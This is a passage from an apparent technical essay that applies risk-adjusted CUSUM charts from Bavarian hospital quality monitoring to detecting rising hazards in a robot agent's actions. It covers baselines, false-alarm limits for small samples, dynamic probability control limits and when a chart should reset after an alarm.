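A real difference from the baseline is also not necessarily a change over time. For hip fractures and infant surgery, the baseline was the 2016 average for all Bavarian hospitals, so a hospital that had always been worse than average could trigger an alarm in 2017 even though nothing there had changed. Seven hospitals had more than one alarm for hip fractures, which Hubig and colleagues interpret as a possible persistent problem. The same difficulty arose in the robot's loading bay, because a chart with a baseline taken from elsewhere can't show whether a hazard is new or was always there.

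Small hospitals are the hardest to monitor. One with seven patients a year and an event rate of 1.25% has no events in 92% of years. If the odds of an event double, it still has none in 84% of years, and no test can detect a change from records without events. At the other extreme, a test at a hospital with 105 hip patients detects a tripling of the odds within the year 99% of the time.

The 5% limit can also fail when there are few patients, because the CUSUM can then take only a few values. In the simulations of infant surgery, small hospitals had an actual false alarm rate of about 15%. For low-risk carotid patients, the simulation set the threshold to zero and the chart raised an alarm at every patient. Hubig and colleagues discarded two of the real carotid charts because their thresholds were unusable.

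Fixing the yearly rate of false alarms also gives large hospitals higher thresholds, because they have more chances of a false alarm. One large hospital had no alarm although a third of its hip patients waited too long, while a smaller hospital where 29% waited too long did have one. The smaller hospital had also grown since 2016, so its threshold was probably too low for its new number of patients.

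### When the agent chooses its own cases

The hospital results carry over to safety costs more directly than the quadcopter and building results. The scoring formula, the simulated thresholds and the delays counted in cases all apply to a robot with hazards of a similar size. An agent's records may be better than a hospital's, because a robot can log each crossing and each fall as it happens. Bavarian hospitals sometimes document several patients at the same time, and the recorded date is usually not the date of treatment, so the order of the outcomes is uncertain.

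Cases do not arrive for a robot as they do for a hospital, because a robot's constraint affects how many wet crossings it makes, while a hospital's chart does not affect who breaks a hip. The robot's mix of cases can also change much faster. A policy update can double its share of wet crossings overnight, while the cardiac patients changed only moderately from one year to the next.

A threshold based on last year's cases would therefore go out of date with every update. Both hospital studies point to a remedy by Zhang and Woodall, dynamic probability control limits. These recalculate the threshold after each case, using the risks of the cases that have arrived, to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. The method should suit an agent that can calculate the hazard of each action before it acts, though Hubig and colleagues warn that such limits are harder to construct and interpret.

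In a hospital, an alarm also starts an investigation and people decide what to change, whereas ETSO changes what counts as safe without human review. The staged response described earlier, with a temporary fallback and an inspection before any lasting ban, is closer to hospital practice.

The investigation also determines where the chart should restart after an alarm. Hubig and colleagues reset the CUSUM to zero each time, but they note that this is appropriate only if someone has found and fixed the problem, which is hard to ensure. Otherwise the chart can restart partway to the threshold, so that a persistent problem soon causes a second alarm. For the robot, a reset to zero makes sense after the cleaners have removed the slick polish, but not if the robot has only spent a day on dry routes.

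For very rare events, German rules require medical staff to explain each extremely adverse outcome in writing, without waiting for a chart to signal a change. Hubig and colleagues recommend combining such reviews with CUSUM charts. An operator could do the same for a ramp that the robot crosses seven times a month. At a hazard of 4% per crossing, about three months in four would pass without a fall, and at 6.4% nearly two in three would. One month's count is therefore weak evidence about the hazard, but an inspection after a single fall might find the new polish.
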